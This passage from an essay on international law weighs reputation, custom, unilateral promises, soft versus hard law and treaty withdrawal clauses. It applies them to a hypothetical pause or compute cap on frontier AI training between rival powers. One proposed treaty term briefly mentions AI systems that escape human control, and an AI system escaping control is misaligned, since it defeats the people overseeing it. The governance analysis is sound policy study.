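A state that breaks a security commitment may lose more than the chance to join future treaties. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that other states see the breach as a threat and respond by arming, forming alliances against the violator or refusing informal help. Blandford cites Soviet violations of the Allies' wartime agreements, which helped to strengthen an alliance system favourable to the United States. On this account, a commitment works partly as a focal point, because it marks when other states should start to worry. Blandford credits international law with this effect, but a clear, public limit without legal force might have some of it too.

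### When outside enforcement weakens cooperation

Scott and Stephan argue in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* that adding a court or an arbitrator can do damage when repeated dealings already hold a norm in place. The parties to an agreement may cooperate out of trust and a wish to keep the relationship going, and outside coercion can crowd out those motives. Scott and Stephan believe this happens in a good many agreements between states, and that the parties to those agreements should limit or exclude coercive enforcement.

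Their evidence comes from studies of contracts between individuals. A study of day-care centres in Haifa by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) shows that the effect can also arise outside contract law. Six centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty and started paying for extra time. Brewster (2013) argues in *Pricing Compliance* that formal remedies in treaties can likewise displace the loss of reputation, so a dispute-settlement clause sometimes makes an obligation easier to breach.

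A parent at a nursery is in a very different position from a cabinet deciding on an arms programme. Scott and Stephan acknowledge the difference and claim only enough similarity to make the comparison worthwhile. They also think some agreements need outside enforcement. Their argument is about courts and penalties, so it gives states no reason to avoid a binding promise that no court can enforce.

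### The Montreal Protocol

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett studies how states can design treaties that enforce themselves. No member would gain by leaving such a treaty, and the other members would be willing to carry out the punishments that back it. His models give little hope for most shared problems, because where cooperation would bring large gains, each country is also strongly tempted to stay out and leave the effort to others.

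Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer escaped this trap largely through its trade rules. Members had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and stop importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Suppose that staying out saves a country 5 but costs it 0.1 in lost trade for every member. The country stays out if there are 20 members, because it loses only 2, but joins if there are 100, because staying out would cost it 10. The negotiators made sure the group would be large from the start by keeping the treaty from taking effect until at least eleven states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

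The trade rules turned a temptation to stay out into something closer to a coordination game, in which each country wants to make the same choice as most others. They also left a margin of safety, since in the example with 100 members, the saving from being outside would have to double before a country had reason to leave. The threat to restrict trade was believable because the restrictions also stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

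Every member of the United Nations has now joined, but it is hard to tell how much the trade rules achieved by themselves. Richer members also paid poorer ones to switch, chemical firms developed substitutes, and American officials estimated that the United States would gain from cutting its use even if it acted alone.

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty, so it legally binds its members, but they also do better by staying in than by leaving. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, was just as binding on its members. But as Brewster notes, shutting a violator out of environmental agreements would only harm the climate further, and Kyoto had no trade rules like Montreal's. In 2011, with its emissions far above its target, Canada gave notice that it would withdraw. It left a year later without facing any trade penalty under the treaty.

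## The view that steady practice can itself become binding

Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, customary international law has no withdrawal clause. Once a customary rule exists, it binds every state that did not object while the rule was forming, even if that state later wants to leave. If a restraint norm became custom, the legal duty would remain after the parties' interests changed, without anyone having negotiated a treaty. But restraint is unusually hard to turn into law, because a state that holds back gives little sign of why.

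### Practice and acceptance

Under the UN International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), a rule of custom needs both a general practice and opinio juris (acceptance of that practice as law), with separate evidence for each. Governments often roll out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, but they do it as a courtesy, so the practice has not become law. States also cannot create custom by declaring what the law should be if they do not act accordingly.

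A practice is general if it is widespread, representative and consistent. The Commission sets no minimum number of states and no minimum period, although some time has to pass. The practice of the states most involved in an activity matters most, so nobody could identify a rule on navigation without looking at what coastal states do. In 1951 the International Court of Justice declined to recognise a ten-mile limit on the width of bays that a state could close off, because some states used a different limit. A rule can still form despite a few breaches. A state that breaks a rule but claims to fall within an exception even strengthens the rule, because it is treating the rule as valid.

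Inaction can count as practice, but only if a state holds back deliberately. The Commission's examples include declining to prosecute foreign officials and refraining from using force. Other states must know about the conduct, so secret restraint does not count. Their silence can then be evidence of opinio juris, provided they had time to respond and the practice affected them enough to call for a response.

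The Commission notes that with prohibitions there may be little to observe except inaction, and the question is usually whether states accept that inaction as law. It suggests that conduct is more likely to reflect a sense of legal duty when it goes against a state's clear interests or places a heavy burden on it. Restraint that rests on shared interest is therefore weak evidence of a duty, because as long as both sides want to hold back, their interests are enough to explain what they do. Their conduct would become good evidence only if one of them kept holding back after its interests had changed, and by then the law would already have to be in place to be of any use.

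### A collision at sea and fifty years without nuclear war

In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch after the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. France objected that only the state whose flag a ship flies may prosecute its crew for such a collision, and pointed out that other states had rarely brought such prosecutions. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927 on its president's casting vote. The judges reasoned that even if prosecutions were rare, this showed only that states had often abstained from them. Abstention could amount to binding custom only if the states had been conscious of a duty to abstain.

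The judges found signs that they had not been. Italian and Belgian courts had exercised criminal jurisdiction in earlier collision cases, and neither France nor Germany had protested, though they probably would have if they had thought it illegal. States reversed the result in a 1958 treaty on the high seas, but the reasoning about abstention is still good law, and the Commission relies on it.

The same problem came up in 1996, when the International Court of Justice answered the UN General Assembly's question about whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. No state had used one in war since 1945. The Court reported that states that considered the weapons illegal presented those five decades of non-use as a custom. Others replied that they had always reserved the right to use them in self-defence, and that circumstances that might justify doing so had fortunately not arisen.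 Both explanations fit the record equally well. The Court found states "profoundly divided" over what non-use meant, and so could not find opinio juris, the belief that the law requires a practice.

General Assembly resolutions did not establish a specific ban on using nuclear weapons either. The Assembly had declared their use illegal many times since 1961, but several of these resolutions drew substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The Court also noted that the Assembly had based the earliest one on general rules about warfare. If a specific ban had existed, the Assembly could have cited it.

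In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice found by eleven votes to three that neither treaty nor custom contained a comprehensive ban. It did hold that the general laws of war apply to nuclear weapons. It also found that using the weapons would generally break those laws, but it could not say whether this was true when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split evenly on that last finding, and the president cast the deciding vote.

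Nuclear deterrence makes it very hard for non-use to become custom. To deter an attack, a government has to keep telling others that it might use its weapons, and the Commission holds that such statements can cancel the legal effect of conduct that would otherwise support a rule. Some states have suspended nuclear tests since the 1990s but reserved the right to resume them, which has a similar effect on any rule against testing. Nuclear threats have returned to everyday politics, according to the European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* (2026).

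### A promise at a press conference

A state can bind itself much faster through public statements than through practice. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the Court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific, and France refused to take part in the case. In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to test underground once that summer's series was over. The president told a press conference in July that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and in October the defence minister said twice that there would be none in 1975.

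The International Court of Justice (1974) held that these statements, taken together, had legally bound France. A state's public promise is binding without a treaty if the state intends to be bound by it. The promise can be spoken or written, and no other state has to accept it or give anything in return. The Court based this on good faith, which also underlies the duty to keep treaties. It added that France had not reserved the right to change its mind arbitrarily. Nine of the fifteen judges agreed that there was nothing left to decide, since Australia had got what it wanted.

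France probably intended none of this. It had always maintained that its tests broke no law, and in an early note it said only that the summer's tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". Australia's attorney-general told the Senate that France had given his country no legal protection. The Court said that judges should interpret narrowly any statement that limits a state's freedom, but it then found a binding promise in remarks that did not mention law. As *Word Made Law* observes, this finding had the advantage of sparing the Court from having to decide whether the tests were illegal, a ruling that might have been ignored.

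France never tested in the atmosphere again, but it had little reason to, because it could now test underground. Judge Forster, who voted with the majority, saw the switch as only a technical step forward. When France announced new underground tests in the Pacific in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case. The Court refused because its judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere, and a state that binds itself in this way is bound only by what it said.

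### How a belief in a duty can come before the duty

Unlike a promise, custom poses a puzzle about how it first becomes binding. If a practice becomes law only when states follow it out of a sense of legal duty, the first states to feel that duty must be mistaken, because there is no rule yet. States that know this cannot hold the belief that would create the rule.

Norman and Trachtman answer that opinio juris is better understood as an intention than as a belief. A state that describes its conduct as legally required is proposing a rule, and other states accept the proposal when they start to describe their own conduct in the same way, so a rule can form without any state being mistaken. States might prefer to propose a rule of law rather than an informal understanding because law already has provisions on matters such as how an injured state may respond. In Norman and Trachtman's image,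 states that accept the rule also make the rest of the legal system a hostage to their compliance.

A chapter in *Panel 1 Customary International Law* (2025) removes the paradox in another way, by defining opinio juris as a general belief among states that it would be desirable to have an authoritative rule now or soon. But this seems to blur the difference between having a law and wanting one. In 1996 a large majority of states plainly wanted a ban on nuclear weapons, and the Court treated their annual call for a treaty as a sign that they did not yet have a ban.

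Norman and Trachtman's version fits better with the evidence lawyers use, which is mostly governments' public statements. It also explains how a restraint norm could begin to turn into law while both sides still want to hold back. They would have to say they regarded it as law. Goldsmith and Posner would give such statements no more weight than other legal talk.

### How a custom holds and then tips

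Unlike a breach of a treaty, which leaves the text unchanged, a breach of custom may begin a new rule. The lawyer Anthony D'Amato, whom Meyer quotes in *How Different Are Treaties and Modern Customary International Law?*, held that custom can change only when departures from the old rule gain legal effect. ESIL's *Rules of Change and the Nature of Customary International Law* argues that such a change, like a new rule, needs the support of both practice and opinio juris.

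In *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law*, Verdier and Voeten (2014) argue that a state that values a customary rule may comply with it even when a breach would benefit it in the short term, because the breach would set a precedent that others might follow.

Suppose a rule is worth 100 to a large state, and breaking it would raise the chance of the rule's collapse by ten percentage points. The state then expects to lose 10 by breaking the rule, so it complies if it would gain only 8. A small state that few others would copy might raise the chance by just two points. If the rule is also worth 100 to that state, it expects to lose only 2, so it breaks the rule for the same gain of 8. After several such breaches, the rule may be worth only 50 to the large state, which then expects to lose 5 by breaking it and does so for the gain of 8.

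A norm of this kind can look secure for decades and then collapse quickly. Verdier and Voeten cite the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models, which show how much can depend on one participant. Suppose that, of five states, one will break the rule whatever happens, a second will break it once one state has, a third once two have, and so on. All five end up breaking it. But if the second state waits for two others to break the rule instead of one, only the first state breaks it. An observer who knew roughly what the five states wanted could therefore still be badly wrong about whether the norm would last.

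The best evidence for the theory comes from state immunity, the rule on suing foreign governments. Absolute immunity, the old version, barred even commercial claims. Most states now follow the restrictive version, which allows them. Verdier and Voeten collected data on whether and when 121 states switched, according to the abstract of *How Does Customary International Law Change?*

Verdier and Voeten (2012), in *How Does Customary International Law Change?*, found no evidence that other states retaliated against those that abandoned the old rule. Such retaliation would be expected if fear of punishment had held the rule in place. The early defectors were mostly small countries, which would have been the easiest to punish but whose example mattered least. States became more likely to switch as more of their export partners switched and as foreign activity within their borders grew. They explained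 their decisions by pointing to what other states had done.

In 1903, for example, a Belgian court let a company sue the Netherlands. The Dutch could have allowed suits against Belgium in return, but Verdier and Voeten note in a reply to their critics that they went on granting every state absolute immunity for several decades. They suggest the Dutch feared that an exception for Belgium would look like abandoning the rule. They see the same caution in diplomacy, where a government whose envoys are attacked will expel diplomats or break off relations, but will not attack the other side's envoys. A serious breach of a treaty may allow the injured state to suspend or end the treaty, but a breach of customary law does not release that state from the rule.

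States abandoned the old rule of absolute immunity gradually. Belgium and Italy cited each other's decisions for the restrictive rule when only a small minority of states followed it, but in 1926 Italy successfully claimed immunity in an American court for a state-owned trading ship. China and the Soviet Union still defended absolute immunity in the 1980s, and China gave it up with a law that took effect in 2024.

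The lack of retaliation is hard to explain if punishment holds custom together, although it concerns only one rule, on which no state's security depended. States may also have followed their trading partners for reasons other than precedent, such as a shared growth in government-owned business. Lorite Escorihuela makes a more basic objection in *The Translation of Common Sense*, similar to the charge of circularity against Goldsmith and Posner. If long-term interest can always explain what short-term interest cannot, compliance will always seem rational. The data answer this objection only in part, because they show who switched first and whom others followed but do not measure how much any government valued the rule.

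### The end of the three-mile limit

The law of the sea seems to offer another case of tipping. By the early twentieth century, most maritime states accepted that a country's territorial waters reached three nautical miles from its coast. After the Second World War more and more states claimed wider zones, and Iceland eventually claimed exclusive fishing rights out to fifty miles. Britain, the United States and Japan defended the old limit. The lawyer Michael Akehurst remarked that Britain came to suffer all the disadvantages of upholding the rule and got none of its advantages. Britain gave in on fishing limits, and in the 1980s it and the United States both adopted territorial waters of twelve miles, the limit in a 1982 UN convention.

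Goldsmith and Posner deny that a general three-mile custom ever existed. On their reading, states had always claimed different distances for different purposes, and they stayed out of each other's waters when they had no reason to enter or when a stronger navy kept them out. If they are right, new interests, such as offshore oil, and changes in states' power to enforce their claims would be enough to explain wider claims.

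Verdier and Voeten concede that some states claimed four or six miles, or special zones against smuggling, but answer that even these claims were modest compared with later ones, so states must have accepted some common limit. That seems right, but it doesn't show that worry about precedent held the limit in place. Britain and the United States had large navies and wanted to sail close to other countries' coasts, so each had a direct interest in narrow territorial waters. State immunity is the stronger case, because Verdier and Voeten could compare many states' decisions over time.

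The states that resisted wider waters also illustrate how a state can avoid being bound by a new custom. It can become a persistent objector, opposing the rule while it is forming and continuing to oppose it afterwards. Under the United Nations conclusions, the state must object clearly, let other states know, and repeat the objection whenever silence might suggest that it has accepted the rule. The rule then does not bind it, with a possible exception for peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart. A state becomes bound if it drops its objection, and one that first objects after the rule has formed is still bound.

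Custom could outlast a change of interests because a state generally cannot withdraw from a customary rule once it is bound. Curtis Bradley and Mitu Gulati argued in *Withdrawing from International Custom* (2010) that states should sometimes be able to leave such a rule by giving notice, as they can leave many treaties. Critics reply that each state would then have less reason to comply, because it could not know how long the others would remain bound.

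### Turning an AI pause into law

A pause in training more powerful AI could start to become custom only if two governments made it their own conduct. The Commission does not count what companies do as practice, so a developer that stopped on its own initiative would not contribute directly. A government would contribute by ordering the pause or refusing permission for a large training run, provided that it was able to allow the training and chose not to, and that the other government knew about it.

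In 1960 the International Court of Justice accepted that long practice between just two states, Portugal and India, could create rights and duties between them. But it rejected Portugal's claim to a right to move soldiers and armed police across Indian territory, because Portugal had asked for permission each time, and India could have refused even if it had always agreed. An AI pause that each government renewed every six months at its own discretion would have the same weakness.

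The governments would also have to describe the pause in legal terms. Each could state that it regarded the pause as a legal duty or, on Norman and Trachtman's account, that it offered to treat it as one if the other did. If either trained a larger system, the other would need to protest that this was unlawful, not just reckless. Calling the pause "voluntary" or reserving the right to resume would suggest that no duty existed. Officials tend to like such phrases because they keep options open.

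Even with the right words, a few months of restraint would probably not be enough to create a binding custom. Custom on outer space formed quickly, but if Finke is right about how fast governments will revise their views of AI, one may change its mind before any rule exists. A public promise like the one that bound France would take effect at once. Each leader could announce that no company in the country would train a system above a stated size until a stated date, and that the government considered itself legally bound. Saying so explicitly would avoid the argument over intention that France's statements caused, although each side would be bound only to the limit it had named.

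A custom between two countries would not bind a third, so the third would not have to object to it to keep its freedom. If the two began to describe the pause as a rule for all states, the third would need to object early, publicly and persistently. Because so few countries can build frontier AI, an objection from one of them might stop a general rule from forming at all. If that country kept training more powerful systems, the others could lose their reason to hold back, even if the law required them to.

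Suppose the pause did become law between two AI powers, and one of them then made the safety breakthrough imagined earlier. It could not end its duty by giving notice. It might claim that the rule had only ever covered systems that nobody could control, which would confirm the rule while exempting its own training run. Worry about precedent would add little to its reasons for complying, because only its rival's reaction would matter, much as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With state immunity, each government had to consider how dozens of others might react to its example.

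If the government could train in secret, it would have even less to fear from the precedent, since nobody can follow an example they don't know about. Verdier and Voeten also accept that concern for precedent gives way when a state's survival is at stake, so their theory predicts that a government would break the rule if it believed its survival depended on getting to more powerful AI first.

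## The view that a binding treaty is needed

Supporters of a binding treaty want states to commit themselves while their interests still agree. Guzman and Meyer explain why a self-enforcing deal, in which each state complies only because the other does, may not be enough. If a state later prefers that both sides break the rule, nothing holds it to the deal. States that foresee such a change may want to bind themselves. Two governments that believe neither gains by cheating might also choose a treaty in case one of them is hiding a motive to cheat or acquires one later.

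Some scholars hold that a treaty constrains a state by making the consequences of a breach worse. Others argue that a legal duty works inside the government, by changing which choices officials consider acceptable and how many people can stop them.

### What a state loses by breaking a treaty

Guzman argues that a state risks more of its reputation when its promise is legally binding, and this argument applies most strongly to treaties. Guzman and Meyer compare reputation to collateral on a loan. A state that signs a treaty pledges more of its reputation, so it loses more if it breaks the treaty.

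Law also gives the injured state more ways to respond. One is the countermeasure, an act that would normally be illegal but that a state may take in response to another state's breach. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, describe a 1978 dispute over an American airline whose Paris-bound passengers changed to a smaller plane in London. France claimed that the change of planes violated its air service agreement with the United States, and it sent a flight back to London before anyone could get off. The United States thought France had broken the agreement, so it partly suspended a benefit French airlines had under it by ordering them to file all their flight schedules. It lifted the order once both governments agreed to arbitration.

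A state may take a countermeasure, which would otherwise be unlawful, only in response to another state's breach of international law. If two AI powers had merely declared that they would limit training, and one of them exceeded the limit, the other could not lawfully suspend an air service agreement in reply. It would have to choose a response that no rule forbids, such as refusing visas, whereas under a treaty it could do either.

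Hathaway and Shapiro think, contrary to critics of international law, that it can be enforced without a police force. Medieval Iceland had no police, but an outlaw lost the protection of the law, so other people could act against him freely. They call this outcasting, which means denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation and membership, and they find it throughout international law. In 1992 the UN Security Council required all states to impose aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions on Libya over the bombing of two airliners. Libya eventually surrendered the suspects, and the Council lifted the sanctions in 2003. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules also apply to members, and one that violates the treaty can lose its right to trade in the controlled chemicals with all the others.

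States can create benefits so that they can later withhold them. An AI treaty might let members buy advanced chips or share safety methods only while they kept to the limit. But Hathaway and Shapiro point out that this kind of exclusion, which they call outcasting, fails against a state with little left to lose, such as Burma's military government, which was already so isolated that other states had few benefits to withdraw. It also works badly against powerful states. Antigua won a case at the World Trade Organization over American restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year. By 2011 it had not done so, probably in part because more than half its imports came from the United States. The states most able to break an AI treaty would be among those that the other members would find hardest to exclude.

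*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) uses "hard" law to mean precise, legally binding obligations that third parties have authority to interpret or apply. Such obligations leave a government less room to explain away what it has done. Suppose a treaty caps the computation used to train a system, and one country's developers spend large amounts of computation generating data for the training run. Each government would probably decide in its own favour whether this counts towards the cap. A precise definition would settle the question in advance, and an independent panel could settle questions that the drafters missed.

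Guzman, in *The Cost of Credibility*, notes that most international agreements have no clause requiring states to submit their disputes to a third party. Without one, the parties are left to argue about what the treaty means.

### Adding a legal cost to the formula

The condition for repeated cooperation can show how much difference these costs might make. Let L be the extra loss that a state suffers because the promise it broke was law. The state then gets T − L instead of T in the round in which it breaks the rule, and the condition for complying becomes

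δ ≥ (T−L−R)/(T−L−P).

In the earlier example, R is 6, P is 2, and T has risen to 11. Without law, the threshold is 5/9, or 0.56, so a state with a δ of 0.5 breaks the rule. If L is 2, the threshold falls to 3/7, or 0.43, so the state complies. Restraint is still worth 12 to it, but breaking the rule is now worth 11 instead of 13.

| T | Threshold without law | Threshold with L = 2 | State with δ = 0.5 |
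|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.33 | 0 | complies either way |
| 11 | 0.56 | 0.43 | complies only with law |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.50 | complies only with law |
| 13 | 0.64 | 0.56 | breaks either way |

Without law, this state stops exercising restraint once T passes 10. With an L of 2, it stops once T passes 12. Law lets restraint survive a wider range of changes, but only up to a limit. Keeping the state restrained at a T of 20 would take an L of 10.

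The timing of the loss also matters. Exclusion from a market may cost a state a little every year instead of a lot at once. For a state with a δ of 0.9, a loss of 1 in every later round is equivalent to losing 9 today, but for a state with a δ of 0.5 it is equivalent to losing only 1. A government that expects advanced AI to transform its position within a few years would therefore care less about a long exclusion than about an immediate penalty of the same total size.

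L may also shrink when it is most needed because, on Guzman's account of reputation, other states think no worse of a government for a breach they all expected. L is as hard to measure as the other payoffs, but the formula shows that a treaty matters most when the temptation to break away is only moderately too strong for shared interest alone to prevent it.

### Law inside the government

The legal scholar Harold Koh, in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), looks at the people and offices within a state, whereas the accounts so far treat the state as one agent weighing gains and losses. Koh describes a process with three steps. First, governments, companies and campaigners dispute some conduct. The dispute then forces a body such as a court or legislative committee to say what the relevant rule requires. Finally, officials build that interpretation into the state's own laws and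 procedures, which Koh calls internalisation. After enough rounds, officials may comply because compliance has become part of their job.

Something like this seems to have happened with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed it to test defences in space. Senators objected that this was not the treaty the Senate had approved, and Congress refused to pay for tests that the older reading forbade. The Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993. The United States had a strong interest in missile defence throughout, and no foreign court was involved.

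An AI treaty could work in the same way if each country wrote the cap on training into its licensing law. A government that changed its mind would then have to amend the law or tell its regulator to ignore it. Some of its officials would probably resist, and the other side might notice the dispute. This resistance would add to L and, unlike reputation, would not depend on what foreigners expected. It could still weaken if legislators wanted to lead in AI as much as the cabinet did.

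Internalisation also depends on institutions that can defy a leader. Guzman and Meyer observe that most governments have no meaningful legal check on the executive's power to make international commitments, and that authoritarian governments are unlikely to have a legislature that restrains the executive. A treaty might therefore restrain one AI power at home more than the other. Even in the United States, the check applies more to joining a treaty than to leaving one. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, but President George W. Bush withdrew the country from the ABM Treaty in 2002 without needing a vote.

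Other scholars trace the pull of law to its legitimacy. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the lawyer Thomas Franck argues that states feel a stronger pull to comply with rules that they think came about by a proper process. The pull is also stronger when a rule is clear, carries recognised marks of authority, treats like cases alike, and fits the wider rules about how states make law. A cap on AI training that exempted one country's military laboratories would treat like cases differently, which on Franck's account would weaken its pull, however formally the parties had signed it.

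Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope go further in *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* (2010). They adapt the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's tests of legality, which include that rules be public, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and that officials follow them. They argue that states feel obliged by rules that meet these tests, but only as long as those states keep up a shared practice of applying them. Toope and Martha Finnemore had made a related argument in a 2001 article, which appears in Simmons and Steinberg's collection *International Law and International Relations* (2007). They argue that legalisation should not be defined by obligation, precision and delegation alone, because law also depends on how well it matches social practice and on who took part in making it.

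This account gives the treaty camp only limited support. If obligation comes from practice, signing a treaty creates little of it at first, and two rivals with no habit of applying rules together would have to develop one. An informal arrangement that both sides applied carefully for years might constrain them more than a treaty they ignored. The account is also hard to test. Raustiala quotes Brunnée and Toope's remark that the existence of law is "best measured by the influence it exerts". By that measure, law without influence would hardly count as law, so no one could show that law had failed to restrain anyone.

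### When heavier penalties do harm

States often choose not to make their agreements binding, which is puzzling if binding law makes promises more credible. Guzman (2003) explains this in *The Design of International Agreements* by comparing treaties with private contracts. A builder who breaks a contract pays damages, so the customer gains what the builder loses. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, but the injured state gains nothing. Retaliation is worse, because it hurts both sides. States seldom agree to pay each other damages in money, and Guzman does not claim to know why.

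A heavier penalty therefore prevents some breaches and makes the rest more wasteful. Guzman and Meyer divide the possible futures into those where the states would comply anyway, those where they would comply only under a treaty, and those where one of them would breach regardless, which match the rows of the table above. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Each breach that a treaty prevents gains the two states 10 in total, and each breach that it fails to prevent loses them an extra 4. If the treaty prevents a breach in 15 futures and fails in 25, the states gain 150 and lose 100, so the treaty is worth having. If it prevents a breach in 5 and fails in 35, they gain 50 and lose 140, and would do better with a non-binding agreement.

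This explains well why states leave many everyday agreements non-binding, but it is less persuasive as advice about AI. If a breach could lead to a disaster, preventing each one might be worth 1,000 instead of 10, and even a treaty that seldom changed anyone's decision would be worth having. The argument would be persuasive again if the penalties themselves were dangerous, for example if a public accusation of treaty-breaking pushed two nuclear powers towards a confrontation.

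Guzman and Meyer's second explanation for soft law is that states expect some rules to need changing. A state may break a rule secretly, hoping the others will keep complying, or openly, hoping they will follow its example. An open breach can improve a bad rule when formal renegotiation would fail because any member could block it. Soft law's lower penalties make both kinds of breach more likely. States should therefore prefer soft law when they are unsure that today's rule will suit them later, when they doubt they could renegotiate it, and when one state or a small group can lead the others to a new rule.

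Their example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed in response to India's nuclear explosion of 1974. Its non-binding guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. By 2005 the United States had come to see India as a stable democracy and a promising market. It negotiated a nuclear deal with India without asking the group first, and Congress changed American law in December 2006. Many of the group's 45 members objected, but in September 2008 the group agreed to allow the trade.

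Rules on frontier AI would probably meet the first two conditions, since a cap that looks sensible today may look pointless after two years of better algorithms. They are less likely to meet the third. The other nuclear suppliers could take their time deciding about India because the American deal did not threaten them. But if one AI power openly trained a system above an agreed limit and invited its rival to accept a higher limit, the rival might see this only as a sudden attempt to gain a lead.

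### Speed, secrecy and revision

The political scientist Charles Lipson gives more practical reasons for avoiding treaties in a 1991 article that Simmons and Steinberg reprint. Informal agreements are easier to adapt when circumstances change, and governments can conclude them quickly because they need no elaborate ratification. They also attract less attention, so an agency can settle a matter with its foreign counterpart without a public fight or interference from other departments. In October 1962, when the American and Soviet governments had days to avoid a nuclear war over Cuba, they reached an informal settlement without waiting for the Senate to approve a treaty. The part about American missiles in Turkey stayed secret for years.

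Lipson thinks these advantages come with drawbacks, sometimes very serious ones. States can abandon a flexible agreement more easily. A government that avoids a ratification debate also never finds out, or shows its partners, how much support the agreement has at home. And it misses the chance to bring together the legislators, officials and private groups who might later defend the agreement. This last drawback supports Koh's argument, because those people would have to carry out internalisation.

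Guzman and Meyer see no reason why states should find it much easier to renegotiate a non-binding text than a treaty, since the number of parties and the voting rule usually matter more than the legal form. They think soft law is flexible mostly because breaking it has milder consequences. If they are right, an AI agreement cannot be as flexible as soft law and as firm as a treaty unless its drafters include a separate procedure for changing the rules.

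Formal and informal agreements can also depend on each other. After the Second World War, the United States formally promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. Lipson points out that it could keep this promise only because European central banks tacitly agreed not to convert most of their dollars. Germany and France stopped holding back when they came to believe that the United States had abandoned its own unspoken commitment to restrain inflation, and the system collapsed, including the formal promise.

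Raustiala and others treat legal form and substance as linked choices, so a demand for binding form may lead states to promise less or accept less monitoring. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, adds that uncertainty about the future affects both choices. Two AI powers might accept data-centre inspections under an informal arrangement they could end next month, but refuse them in a treaty. Or they might sign a treaty so vague that it forbade nothing either of them wanted to do.

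A non-binding agreement also does not always make a binding one easier to reach. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that states also use one kind of agreement to undermine the other. A government that disliked a binding cap on AI training could sponsor a non-binding declaration in another forum in favour of open development, then cite it whenever someone invoked the cap.

### Leaving by the rules

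A treaty can hold a state whose interests have changed only if the state cannot easily leave. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 allows it only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the departing party must give at least twelve months' notice. Otherwise, the party has to rely on a provision such as Article 62, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances and sets strict conditions that a mere change of mind would not meet.

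States could in principle write an AI treaty that nobody could lawfully leave. Finke surveyed the exit terms of nine agreements on arms and the environment and found that all of them allow withdrawal. None sets out a condition, such as success, under which the whole treaty would end. Their drafters concentrated on the state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

| Agreement | Reason required for leaving | Notice |
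|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | none | two years, ending no earlier than December 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | extraordinary events | six months |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | extraordinary events | three months |
| START, on strategic nuclear arms (1991) | extraordinary events | six months |
| Paris Agreement, on climate (2015) | none | one year, after the first three years |
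| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | extraordinary events | twelve months, or longer if the state is at war |

The phrase "extraordinary events" comes from a standard clause in arms treaties, which lets a party leave if it decides that such events, related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests. In practice, the departing state has to explain its reasons but does not need anyone's permission. Other parties may still contest the exit. For example, many states do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced in 2003.

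An exit clause lets a state leave a treaty lawfully and avoid most of L, but a notice period removes most of the gain from doing so. Once the state gives notice, its rival can prepare to race as well, so the state loses the advantage of moving first. It gets R while the notice runs and something close to P afterwards, but never T. In the example, where R is 6 and P is 2, a state gains nothing by leaving this way. It would gain only if it had come to prefer an open race to mutual restraint, or if it expected still to be ahead when the notice ran out. A notice period does not stop a state that would rather cheat than leave lawfully.

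### A four-month notice period for AI

Finke proposes exit terms for an agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap training compute. The terms are for a scenario in which no member could technically stop another's AI development. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap. These would cover catastrophic misuse, severe harm to society and AI systems that escape human control. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

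The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, until then well behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned schedule Finke found for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre was twelve months, but developers had finished one frontier facility in about four. A longer notice period might let the outsider catch up while the members were still bound. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. In a study of 86 agreements by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

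How long withdrawal should take depends on how quickly outsiders can build frontier AI and whether the members can see them doing it. If construction times fall, four months will be too long. If the members can track the world's supply of chips and predict a rival's progress, they may not need to be able to leave so quickly. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because such clauses have led to disputes under other treaties.

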